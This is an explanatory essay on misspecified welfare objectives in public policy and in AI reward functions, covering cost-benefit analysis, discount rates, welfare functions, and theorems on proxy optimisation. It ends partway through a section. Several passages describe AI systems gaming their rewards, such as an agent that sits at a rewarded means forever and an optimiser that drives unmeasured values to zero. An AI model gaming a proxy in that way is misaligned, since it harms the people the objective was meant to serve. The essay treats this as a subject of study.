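# Misspecified welfare objectives in public policy and AI, and how to correct them before irreversible decisions

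## Welfare objectives in policy and AI

A welfare objective is a statement of what is good for people, precise enough to be used to choose between options. A finance ministry uses one when it adds up the costs and benefits of a new railway. A company that trains an AI system uses one when it scores the system's answers and adjusts the system so that later answers score higher. Neither can consult the public on every choice, so both write the values down once and apply them repeatedly. An error in the written values therefore affects all of those choices.

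The *encoded objective* is the formula, measure or training signal that a government or an AI system actually optimises. The *intended values* are what the people served by that government or system want the objective to capture. Those people may disagree about these values, and possibly nobody knows them in full. Most encoded objectives rest on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the intended values, such as exam results for education or clicks for usefulness.

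No proxy fits the intended values perfectly, but the mismatch does not always affect the decision. Suppose a road appraisal has no entry for birdsong. Birdsong is then an *unmentioned attribute*, something people value that does not appear in the encoded objective. The omission changes nothing if every route avoids the woods, but it may change which route is chosen if the cheapest one runs through a wood. When it does change the choice, it is a *misspecification*, a difference between the encoded objective and the intended values that changes which option the decision maker chooses.

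### A social welfare function at work

In economics, a *social welfare function* is a rule that combines many people's well-being into one ranking or score of outcomes. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, writes it as F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where each V measures how well one person is doing. Whoever writes such a function has to decide whom to include, how to measure each person's welfare, and how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

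The choice of F can reverse a decision. Suppose a tax cut would leave three people with well-being scores of 9, 8 and 2, and a new clinic would leave them with 6, 6 and 5. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) describes two standard functions that would rank these policies differently. The utilitarian function adds the scores, so the tax cut ranks higher, with 19 to the clinic's 17. The Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the worst-off person's score, so the clinic ranks higher, with 5 to the tax cut's 2.

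In *What is the General Welfare?*, Manski (2025) points out that the US Constitution refers to the general welfare without defining it, and that economists who study policy have had to guess at a welfare function instead of taking one from society. He worries that their guesses are often far from what citizens want, which varies considerably from person to person.

Governments usually apply social welfare functions through cost-benefit analysis. British departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) when they propose significant public spending. *The Green Book* counts the welfare of UK residents and a few other groups, such as recipients of foreign aid.

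Officials begin by putting a price on each effect. They start from market prices, and where no market exists they infer a price: the value of a park from how much more people pay for houses near it, or the value of a free beauty spot from the time and money people spend getting there. Effects that resist pricing, such as a gain in national security, go into the advice as plain numbers or as words. Officials then discount, which means that they shrink each future amount according to how far off it is. At the standard rate of 3.5% a year after inflation, £1,000 of benefit in year 5 counts as £842 today. Last, they add up the discounted benefits and subtract the discounted costs. The result is the net present social value, or NPSV:

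NPSV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

where Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate.

An extra £1,000 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one, so officials may also weight benefits by income. To find a group's weight, they divide the national median income by the group's median income and raise the result to the power 1.3. A group on half the national median gets a weight of about 2.46. The table applies the method to two invented schemes. Each costs £4,000 at the outset, paid by households on the national median income.

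| Scheme | Benefit in each of years 1 to 5 | Who receives it | NPSV without weights | NPSV with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,000 | Households on the national median income | +£515 | +£515 |
| B | £700 | Households on half the national median income | −£839 | +£3,782 |

Without weights, scheme A wins and scheme B looks like a waste of money, but applying weights makes scheme B the clear winner. The schemes are the same in both columns, and only the rule for combining effects on different people has changed. HM Treasury requires officials who use weights to show the unweighted figure as well. Leaving the weights out is still a choice about how to value people's gains because, as Kasy observes, a plain sum of money gives an extra euro for a billionaire the same value as one for a starving person.

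The total is only one factor in the decision. Officials drop any option that would miss the government's stated aims before they compare totals, and HM Treasury tells them not to reject a scheme merely because its benefit-cost ratio falls below some threshold. Ministers then weigh the total against the unpriced effects, the risks, the cost to public funds and who gains.

### How human judgements become a training signal

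The counterpart in AI is a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to what a system does. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI where the idea is most explicit, the system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Most chess moves earn no reward by themselves, so a chess program learns to estimate how likely each move in a position is to lead to a win, and it plays the move with the highest estimate.

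No rule determines whether an answer to a medical question was helpful and honest, in the way that the rules of chess determine who won a game. Developers therefore train a *reward model* on human judgements and use its scores to train the AI system. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. The developer collects requests of the sort that users make and has the system write two or more answers to each.
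2. Raters, working from written guidelines, mark which answer they think better.
3. The developer trains the reward model to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score, and a wider gap between two scores means a more confident prediction. In a common version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.
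4. The developer trains the original system to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

The trained reward model scores far more answers than the raters could read, including kinds that no rater saw. Developers also use rewards that need no raters, such as whether a program passes its tests, and some have another AI model compare answers against written principles.

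Like the AI developer, a Treasury economist who estimates the value of a park from house prices infers what people value from what they choose. A minister can overrule the economist's cost-benefit total, but in a training run the score adjusts the system directly and repeatedly, and nobody reviews each adjustment.

### Wrong objectives, wrong forecasts and mislearned goals

A policy or an AI system can turn out badly for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

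A *wrong objective* is a formula or signal that ranks options in an order that the people it serves would reject. Korinek and Balwit give the example of a recommendation system that maximises the time people spend on a social network. As a side effect, it increases political polarisation, which the objective doesn't take into account.

With a *wrong forecast*, the objective is sound but the prediction of consequences is mistaken. For example, HM Treasury says projects tend to cost more, take longer and deliver less than officials expect, so it requires officials to correct their estimates from the start, preferably by the average size of past errors.

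A system has a *mislearned goal* when it learns a goal other than the one it was given, which AI researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose developers reward a game-playing program for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. A program that has learned to fetch coins and one that has learned to run right will earn identical rewards throughout training. If the developers then move the coin, the program that learned to run right will go past it, even though nothing was wrong with the reward.

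Better evidence helps correct wrong forecasts, and more varied training and testing help when an AI system learns the wrong goal from its training, but neither fixes an objective that was specified wrongly. An official with perfect foresight, or a system that learned exactly what its reward specified, would carry out a wrong objective more thoroughly. The discussion below focuses on wrong objectives.

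Real cases often mix the failures. The 3.5% discount rate is one. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, set out the sum behind it:

r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

Here δ is a pure preference for having things sooner, g is the expected growth of consumption per head, μ is how fast the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer, and L is an allowance for catastrophes. The growth forecast of 2% is the average for 1949 to 1999. Freeman and Groom think it is too high and recommend 1.5%. The preference for having things sooner is a value judgement. Some people hold that it should be zero, and growth statistics cannot settle whether they are right. Freeman and Groom would keep it at 0.5%. With changes to other terms as well, they recommend a rate of 3%, which would raise the present value of £1,000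 in year 30 from £356 to £412. Someone who sees only the final rate cannot tell how much of it comes from forecasts and how much from value judgements.

In AI, too, it can be hard to distinguish a wrong objective from a failure of implementation. Korinek and Balwit divide delegation into three stages, in which a person identifies her goals, conveys them, and has the system turn them into actions. A wrong objective enters at the first or second stage. In one of their examples, a developer who wants a CV-screening system free of racial bias removes race from the data, but the system infers it from names, addresses and schools and repeats past bias. They class this as a failure of implementation. If the system was trained to agree with past hiring decisions, however, the encoded objective was wrong from the start.

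### Two correction cycles

Voters can replace the people who set welfare objectives for public policy, within about five years in Britain and every two years for the US House of Representatives. AI developers can change the guidelines, the raters or the reward model before the next training run, which may be only months away. The *correction interval* is the time between two opportunities to change the encoded objective or stop pursuing it, during which decisions continue to follow the old objective.

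An objective can go uncorrected even when there are regular opportunities to correct it. Britain has held seven general elections since 1999, but nobody campaigns on the discount rate, and its growth figure still describes the half-century that ended that year. Freeman and Groom recommend that the Treasury review the rate at least every five years, which would give this part of the objective a correction cycle separate from elections.

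The comparison between voters and developers is limited because voters disagree with one another. Suppose Ann ranks a hospital above a school above a park, Ben ranks the school above the park above the hospital, and Cath ranks the park above the hospital above the school. By two votes to one they prefer the hospital to the school, the school to the park, and the park to the hospital, so majority voting yields no best option. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining people's rankings that meets a few modest conditions has a problem of this sort, unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit conclude that society's preferences give only a partial ordering, which ranks options where nearly everyone agrees and leaves the rest unranked. An election therefore changes who decides but does not uncover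 a single set of intended values against which to check the formula.

A developer's management can settle the firm's internal disagreements. The developer answers to that management, its customers and regulators, but many of the people its system affects belong to none of these groups, and those who never used the product have no say in the next training run. Kasy presumes that firms chiefly pursue profit, and expects them to change course when strikes, consumer boycotts, press coverage, laws or court rulings make the old course expensive.

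Korinek and Balwit describe two versions of the social-network case. In the first, the operator is dismayed by the polarisation. They call this a failure of direct alignment, because the system departs from its own operator's goals. In the second, the operator learns of the polarisation and carries on. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system serves the operator at the expense of everyone else. A shorter correction interval helps in the first case, because the operator will use the next opportunity to change the signal. It does not help in the second, where pressure to change the signal has to come from outside the firm.

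### Decisions that outlast the cycle

Elections and retraining can correct a mistake only if its effects can be reversed. An *irreversible decision* is one that people cannot undo, or could undo only with losses greater than the benefits. If a government floods a valley for a reservoir, a later government may drain the water, but the old woodland and the village will not come back. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, anyone can copy and run it. The developer can correct the training signal for its next model but cannot recall those copies. When a decision is irreversible, waiting for better information can be valuable in itself, so an organisation has reason to set a *hold point*, a stage at which work must stop until someone with the authority releases it. In these examples, the hold point comes before engineers close the dam's gates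 or anyone uploads the model's weights.

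## How a written objective omits or misweighs what people value

A welfare objective can be wrong in what it includes, how much weight it gives each item, how it combines results for different people, or what data it uses to measure each item. It can also reward a means to something people want as if they wanted the means for its own sake, a mistake that can do more harm than one might expect.

### What GDP and life-satisfaction scores leave out

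Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. It leaves out unpaid child care, leisure and clean air, and it ignores who receives the income. Manski points out that macroeconomists still mostly use GDP as a proxy for general welfare and treat inequality as secondary. The main economic models of climate policy have the same gap. They express the damage from warming as lost output, and the modeller looks for the policy that minimises the discounted sum of that loss and the cost of cutting emissions. A flood that costs a rich city $1 billion of output counts the same as a drought that costs a poor region $1 billion, although the drought may ruin far more people.

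An alternative to GDP is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, since their answers could reflect health, friendship and leisure as well as income. In *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart’s Law*, the economists Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz and Kimball warn that a single question of this kind probably gives income too little weight, whereas GDP gives it too much. They draw on an earlier study in which people chose between hypothetical options and predicted which would make them happier or more satisfied. People were more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to predict that it would increase their happiness or satisfaction. For example, someone might take the better-paid of two jobs while expecting the other to make her happier. Both conclusions about income's weight assume that the choices show what people want.

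People's answers may also give too little weight to the future or to foreigners. If they do, a government trying to raise the national score would spend too little on education and foreign aid. The four economists favour combining many questions into one index, though they say the method still has theoretical and practical problems.

Benjamin and his co-authors' argument depends on treating people's choices as a better guide than their predictions of happiness, but people may choose the better-paid job by mistake. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, show how little officials can conclude once they allow for mistakes. Suppose officials know that treatments A and B would each cure half of all patients, and must decide whether to let patients choose between them. If A works for exactly the patients whom B fails, every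 patient recovers if all choose correctly, and none recovers if all choose wrongly. To predict the result, officials would need to know which treatment suits each patient and how often patients choose badly, and it is hard to infer both from the choices alone. Benjamin and his co-authors answer that the gap between choices and predicted happiness persists in settings where other explanations are less plausible, but they still call the right weighting an open question.

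Some omissions are deliberate. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbine emissions, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it would stop putting a money value on the harm to health that its air-pollution rules prevent. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency argued that the dollar figures had conveyed more certainty than was justified, and said it would look for other methods and keep reporting how much pollution each rule avoids. Until then, the money totals will include the cost to industry but no health gains. This need not change the rules themselves, because the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health. The omission misspecifies the objective only where the money total affects the decision.

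### Weights on money and on time

An objective can include everything that matters and still weigh it badly. When economists measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, they give more weight to people who can afford to pay more. Suppose a police force can send an extra patrol to one of two equally sized districts, and the patrol would prevent the same number of burglaries in either. Each household would pay £200 a year for the patrol in the wealthy district and £50 in the poor one. By this measure, the benefit is four times as large in the wealthy district.

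Manski discusses a review of research on criminal-justice policy in which the reviewers admit that their method would move police from poor to wealthy districts. They defend it with the Kaldor–Hicks test. A policy passes this test if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay any compensation.

The income weights in *The Green Book* offer one remedy. If households in the poor district have half the national median income and those in the wealthy district have twice the median, the weights are about 2.46 and 0.41. The patrol is then worth £123 per household in the poor district and £81 in the wealthy one, so the poor district now ranks first.

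A discount rate sets how much weight future harms and benefits receive, and over a century small differences in the rate have very large effects. A harm of $1 million that will occur in 100 years has a present value of about $1,150 at 7%, $52,000 at 3% and $138,000 at 2%. An official who uses 2% would therefore be willing to pay 120 times as much to prevent the harm as one who uses 7%.

US regulators have used all three rates within the past few years. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to analyse their regulations in Circular A-4. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, recounts that OMB's earliest guidelines set a default rate of 10% after inflation and tax, and that OMB lowered it to 7% in 1992. The first Circular A-4, issued in 2003, used 7% for effects on investment and 3% for effects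 on consumption.

In April 2023 OMB proposed a single default discount rate of 1.7%, based on the return on safe government debt. Cordes, one of the economists OMB invited to review the draft, thought 1.7% was too precise. He also thought it was too low, because it came from a period when central banks were deliberately holding interest rates down. He suggested 3%, with alternatives of 2% and either 4% or 5%. Xie reports in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the final version, issued in November 2023, raised the default to 2%.

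That version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). Later that January, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which was in force again when Cordes published his account in February 2026.

| Version of Circular A-4 | Default discount rate | Value today of $1 million of harm in 100 years |
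|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 7% and 3% | $1,150 and $52,000 |
| Draft, April 2023 | 1.7% | $185,000 |
| Final, November 2023 | 2% | $138,000 |
| 2003 text, reinstated in 2025 | 7% and 3% | $1,150 and $52,000 |

In September 2025 the EPA told staff to use discount rates of 7% and 3% in COBRA, its program for estimating the health benefits of cleaner air. The program's default was still 2%, so staff had to enter the rates by hand, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that tracks changes to federal websites. EDGI opposes the return to these older rates and notes that, nearly ten months after the president's order, OMB had not sought the peer review that experts cited by EDGI say the law requires.

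EDGI also writes that experts in economics and philosophy widely support the 2% rate. However, *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, written by one of the reviewers OMB consulted, reports that most of them thought the proposed changes to the discount rate ill-advised. They were only a handful of invited reviewers, but their views are reason enough to qualify EDGI's claim of wide support.

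As with the British rate, better data would settle only part of this dispute, because the rest is about values. Nobody can ask people who are not yet born what discount rate they would choose. Manski observes that climate modelers do not ask living people either, and choose the rate themselves. In 2007 the economist Nicholas Stern used a low rate and called for fast, deep cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus used a higher one and recommended slow, moderate cuts.

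The main total in the 2003 circular also covers only citizens and residents of the United States, and agencies report effects on other countries separately. Cordes suggests giving partial weight to effects on foreigners. Research indicates that Americans would pay something for environmental benefits abroad, though perhaps less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit, and an agency could use the amount they would pay per dollar as the weight.

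### Combining the scores of different people

The utilitarian and Rawlsian functions, which ranked the tax cut and the clinic differently, belong to one family of rules for combining people's scores, the power means, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use to define social welfare:

W = [(u₁^q + … + uₙ^q) / n]^(1/q)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the well-being scores of n people, all above zero, and q sets how much inequality counts against an outcome. When q is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes for a fixed group of people the same way the utilitarian sum does. As q falls, low scores pull the result down further. The formula is undefined at q = 0, but as q approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their scores. As q approaches minus infinity, the result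 approaches the lowest score, the Rawlsian minimum, and as q approaches plus infinity, it approaches the score of the best-off person.

The table compares an unequal outcome, where two people have well-being of 9 and 1, with an equal one, where both have 4.

| q | Rule | (9, 1) | (4, 4) | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +∞ | Maximum | 9 | 4 | (9, 1) |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 5 | 4 | (9, 1) |
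| ½ | Halfway between the two means | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 3 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| −∞ | Minimum | 1 | 4 | (4, 4) |

The ranking of these two outcomes reverses at q = ½, so the choice between them depends on whether q is set to 0.4 or 0.6. Very few people have an opinion about which it should be.

The ranking can also depend on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to every score changes the outcomes to (19, 11) and (14, 14), but people are as well off as before and the gaps between them are the same. The geometric mean of the unequal outcome is now about 14.5, so it ranks above the equal outcome, whose mean is 14. The arithmetic mean and the minimum rank the outcomes as before. Anyone who uses the geometric mean therefore has to define what a score of zero means and justify that choice.

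*Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) considers a rule outside this family, which judges a policy by a quantile of well-being, such as the median, instead of the sum. The median stays the same however badly off the people below it are.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that, given an accurate enough model of how policies affect people, a computer can very probably find a policy that brings W close to its best achievable value. The proof takes q as given, so the same guarantee would hold if a government had picked the wrong q.

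### Predicting cost in place of need

Data can mislead even when the items, weights and combining rule are all sound. Many US hospitals use software to choose patients for extra support, such as a nurse who helps them manage several illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) examined one widely used product. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but the developer had trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year. The software did not use race as an input.

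The researchers compared the scores of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one large teaching hospital with the patients' medical records. The software forecast cost well, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, which the researchers attributed largely to poorer access to care.

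To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a programme that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients who had fallen below the threshold, until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software's developer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same pattern, so the result is not limited to one hospital.

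Working with the developer, the researchers tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone, and the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. A more accurate forecast of cost would have left the problem in place.

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule that forbids health providers to discriminate through the tools they use to support care decisions. From May 2025 it also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A hospital could carry out that search and still miss the cost software, because the software didn't use race as an input. To find such an error, the hospital would have to compare patients' scores with their actual health, as in the audits discussed under "Detecting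 that an objective is wrong".

### Means mistaken for ends

Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. Her choice is the same in both cases, but if she likes the taste, a helpful AI assistant should cook vegetables more often, and if she is thinking of her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this example to introduce a theorem about reward functions that give credit for a means to an end.

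The theorem concerns a system that moves between three states.

1. In the *common state* nothing is gained or lost. At each step the system can try to leave, and it succeeds with a small probability ε.
2. Leaving takes it to the *instrumental goal*, a necessary but unpleasant stage that costs 1 for each step spent there. The system can stay or move on.
3. Moving on takes it to the *terminal goal*, which is what people want and earns a large reward M. The system then returns to the common state.

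If ε = 1/100 and M = 100, a system that always moves on spends about 100 steps waiting, loses 1, gains 100 and starts again. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step, which is the best possible result.

Now suppose that people are pleased to see the system reach the instrumental goal, so the developer's reward function scores that goal at +5 instead of its true reward of −1. Moving on scores 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 a step. Staying at the instrumental goal scores 5 at every step, so a system that maximises the score will stay there for good. Measured by what people want, it loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result. A score of +1, a hundredth of the reward for the terminal goal, would have had the same effect.

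To state the general result, Marklund and colleagues use the *value* of a state, which is the reward a person can expect from that state onwards, compared with the long-run average. They consider a reward function that blends the true reward r with the value V:

learned reward = (1 − β) × r + β × V

The share β measures how far the function treats means as ends. Under the theorem, for any fixed β above zero, the system ends up with the worst possible average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. A smaller β requires a larger M and a smaller ε.

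Standard ways of learning a reward from human choices can produce this blend. Raters compare short stretches of behaviour and tend to favour those that end in a promising position. The usual method assumes they judged only what happened within the stretch, so it counts the promise of the end position as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that when raters compare single steps from the same starting point, the method learns the value function, apart from a constant, which corresponds to β = 1 in the formula. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help.

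Marklund and colleagues say that their theorem about slight errors applies only to the three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever a valuable outcome is rarely available but people or systems can repeat a costly step towards it as often as they like. Public bodies can create these conditions too. For example, a research council that rewarded universities for grant applications as well as discoveries would probably receive a great many applications.

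The damage each of these errors does also depends on how hard a system optimises (see "Why optimising a wrong objective can make things worse").

### When people disagree about the right objective

Calling an objective misspecified seems to imply that a correct one exists. If people want different things, perhaps no welfare function is correct, and so none can be misspecified.

Manski describes economists' welfare functions as guesses and says that economists shape them partly to keep the mathematics manageable. He adds that they sometimes choose a function because it justifies a policy they already favour. In research on income tax, economists have usually assumed that everyone has the same tastes for spending and leisure, and they decide for themselves how much extra weight to give the worse-off. Taxpayers may also care how other people fare, or whether the law treats similar people alike.

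Some theorists have tried to work out a rule that everyone would accept. Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi each imagined people choosing a society's rules without knowing what position they would hold in it. Harsanyi concluded that they would maximise average well-being and so choose (9, 1) over (4, 4). Rawls concluded that they would protect whoever came off worst and so choose (4, 4). A government could ask citizens which rule they prefer, but their answers would differ, and it would then need another rule to combine them.

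People can agree on a broad value such as equity and still disagree about what it requires. Suppose two groups of patients respond differently to a treatment. Treating both groups at the same rate will leave one healthier, so doctors who aim for equal health have to treat them at different rates. In the October 2025 revision of his paper, Manski argues that formally defining each idea of equity will not end such disagreements but should clarify what they are about.

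One person's convictions can also conflict. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) describes several proofs of this by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. In the simplest, four principles that most people find reasonable together produce a circular ranking. The following example uses invented numbers to show how.

1. Begin with a million people who have excellent lives, scored at 90. Raise them all to 91, and add a huge number of people whose lives score 1, which is just worth living. The original people are better off and the new ones have lives worth living, so the change has not made things worse.
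2. Replace this population with one of the same size in which everyone scores 2. If the added group was large enough, the gain in equality makes the new population at least as good.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3, which is plainly an improvement.
4. Compare the result, an enormous population whose lives are all barely worth living, with the million excellent lives at the beginning. Most people judge the original million to be at least as good.

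Steps 1 to 3 together imply that the enormous population is better than the original million, and step 4 contradicts this. No complete ranking from best to worst can satisfy all four principles. Eckersley argues that learning an objective from human judgements will not avoid the problem, because human supervisors would give the same circular answers. A road appraisal is unlikely to raise this conflict, since it hardly affects how many people will ever live, but Eckersley argues that smaller versions already arise when a hospital system allocates scarce treatment, or in any other decision that trades one group's lives and health against another's.

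Eckersley proposes letting an objective leave some comparisons open. In a circle of four comparisons like this one, at least two have to stay open, because if only one did, the other three would settle it. When the objective cannot rank the options, the system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or search for an option that is clearly better, but Eckersley considers none of these ideal.

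Disagreement limits what "misspecified" can mean, but an encoded objective can still be misspecified for a particular person or group if it leads to a choice they would reject on reflection. Anyone who calls an objective misspecified therefore has to say whose values they mean. The criticism is strongest when it holds on every view in the dispute. For example, an objective that selected (4, 4) when (5, 5) was available would be wrong by every rule in the power-mean table.

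The hospital software nearly meets this standard. Hospitals ran the programme to help the patients with the greatest needs, so the software failed to serve the hospitals' own aim, regardless of one's views on fairness between groups. The system that never moves on from the instrumental goal fails in the same way, because the people whose choices trained it would rank that result last.

Discount rates are harder to judge, because anyone who calls 7% misspecified is taking a side in a dispute about values. An analyst who wants to stay neutral can compare the options at each rate that informed people defend. If the same option comes out best at 2%, 3% and 7%, the dispute doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, the decision depends on the rate, and someone who answers to the public should choose it openly. Cordes similarly would have agencies report the total without income weights, show separately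 who gains and who loses, and leave the weighting to decision makers and the political process.

An AI developer who relies on an ordinary reward model has no such separate account. The model learns to give two answers nearly equal scores when half the raters strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other, but also when all the raters find them about equally good. The developer cannot tell from the scores alone which has happened.

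## Why optimising a wrong objective can make things worse

Suppose a health ministry ranks hospitals by waiting times. At first, managers shorten waits by scheduling operations better, and patients benefit. When managers run out of such improvements, they can still shorten waits by taking nurses away from follow-up care, which the ministry does not measure. Patients' health then gets worse even though waiting times keep falling.

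Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about a version of it in monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This wording does not specify when a target stops being useful, or whether pursuing it further merely wastes effort or leaves people worse off than when they started.

### A model of an incomplete objective

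Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L attributes. Each attribute is a number, and more of it is better. Their model has three other parts:

- *True utility* is a score that rises with every attribute. It represents the intended values.
- A *resource constraint* limits which states of the world are feasible. Every attribute uses up resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a lower bound, below which it cannot fall.
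- *Proxy utility* is the encoded objective. It rises with each attribute it includes, but it includes only J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L. The rest are unmentioned attributes.

An optimiser starts from the present state and moves through feasible states towards the highest possible proxy utility. The model does not specify the route, so its results hold for any optimisation method.

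In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a company that ranks online posts cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four values. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the values can total at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each value is 5.

Community well-being is very hard to measure, so the company tells its system to maximise revenue plus engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, for a total of 18, and no attribute can fall below zero. The system may reach the best state, but it will move past it because it can still raise revenue and engagement. It ends with about 7.1 for each of those and zero for the other two, a total of about 14.1. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated their example, true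 utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

Their Theorem 1 explains the zeros. If the optimiser settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the optimiser has settled in a state where an unmentioned attribute, say diversity, is above its lower bound.
2. Reduce diversity slightly. This frees some resources and leaves proxy utility unchanged.
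3. Spend those resources on a little more revenue. Proxy utility rises.
4. A feasible state with higher proxy utility therefore exists, so the optimiser had not finished, which contradicts step 1.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth points out that this proof makes no assumptions about true utility. The theorem therefore also applies to a proxy that nobody values for its own sake, such as a step count used as a measure of health.

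The proof depends on every attribute competing for the same resources. That assumption can fail when an attribute that the proxy omits helps to produce one that it includes. GDP leaves out health, for example, but a government that maximised GDP would still want workers to be well enough to work. It would have less reason to look after people who have retired.

Theorem 1 also does not imply that anyone loses. Suppose true utility is x + 2y, x + y cannot exceed 5, and the proxy is y alone. The optimiser drives x to zero and y to 5, which also maximises true utility. This is because resources add less utility when used for x, the attribute the proxy omits, than when used for y.

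### A worked example with two attributes

Neth also gives an example in which the optimiser does cause a loss. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true utility is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources are limited so that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of happiness (x) or beauty (y) uses twice as many resources as the one before. The best state divides resources equally between them, with x and y both at about 3.32 and a true utility of about 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the encoded objective includes only x.

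The table shows one possible route from (3, 3). The optimiser first uses the spare resources, then cuts beauty to free up resources for more happiness.

| Stage | x (proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Beauty cut to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Beauty cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Beauty cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every stage, while true utility rises once and then falls. The trades also get worse, since giving up the first unit of beauty adds about 0.42 units of happiness and giving up the last adds 0.08.

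From (2, 2), where true utility is 4, the same optimisation also ends at (4.25, 0), which leaves people slightly better off. Stopping along the way at (4, 2) would have given a true utility of 6. Whether fully optimising this proxy does harm therefore depends on how good things were at the start.

### How much true utility can fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The condition, which Neth calls Compactness, concerns the set of states that meet the resource constraint and have a true utility of at least some level u, ignoring the attributes' lower bounds. This set must be compact for every u, however low, which means that it includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction either breaks the resource constraint or brings true utility below u.

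By Theorem 2, Compactness is equivalent to the following condition. For every utility level u and every continuous proxy that omits at least one attribute, optimising the proxy eventually lowers true utility to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Compactness leads to this result because it guarantees that, among the states with a true utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy utility. From that state, the optimiser can cut an attribute missing from the proxy a little further and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes. The new state has a higher proxy utility than any state in the set. An optimiser that reaches the highest possible proxy utility must therefore leave the set, so true utility falls below u.

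Neth's example satisfies Compactness. If beauty could fall to −10 instead of stopping at zero, the optimiser would end with x at about 4.32 and true utility at about −5.7. A lower minimum for beauty would allow a larger loss.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason that Compactness holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it holds if two technical conditions are met and the extra utility per unit of resources spent on each attribute shrinks towards zero as that attribute grows. Many real goods have diminishing returns; for example, the tenth hour of television in a day adds less utility than the first.

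### Neth's replacement conditions

The first of Neth's two objections to Compactness is that it is too weak to guarantee harm. In his example, Compactness holds from both starting points, yet optimising from (2, 2) improves the outcome because the lower bound stops beauty from falling any further. Theorem 2 describes what would happen if the bounds were low enough, but in practice they may not be.

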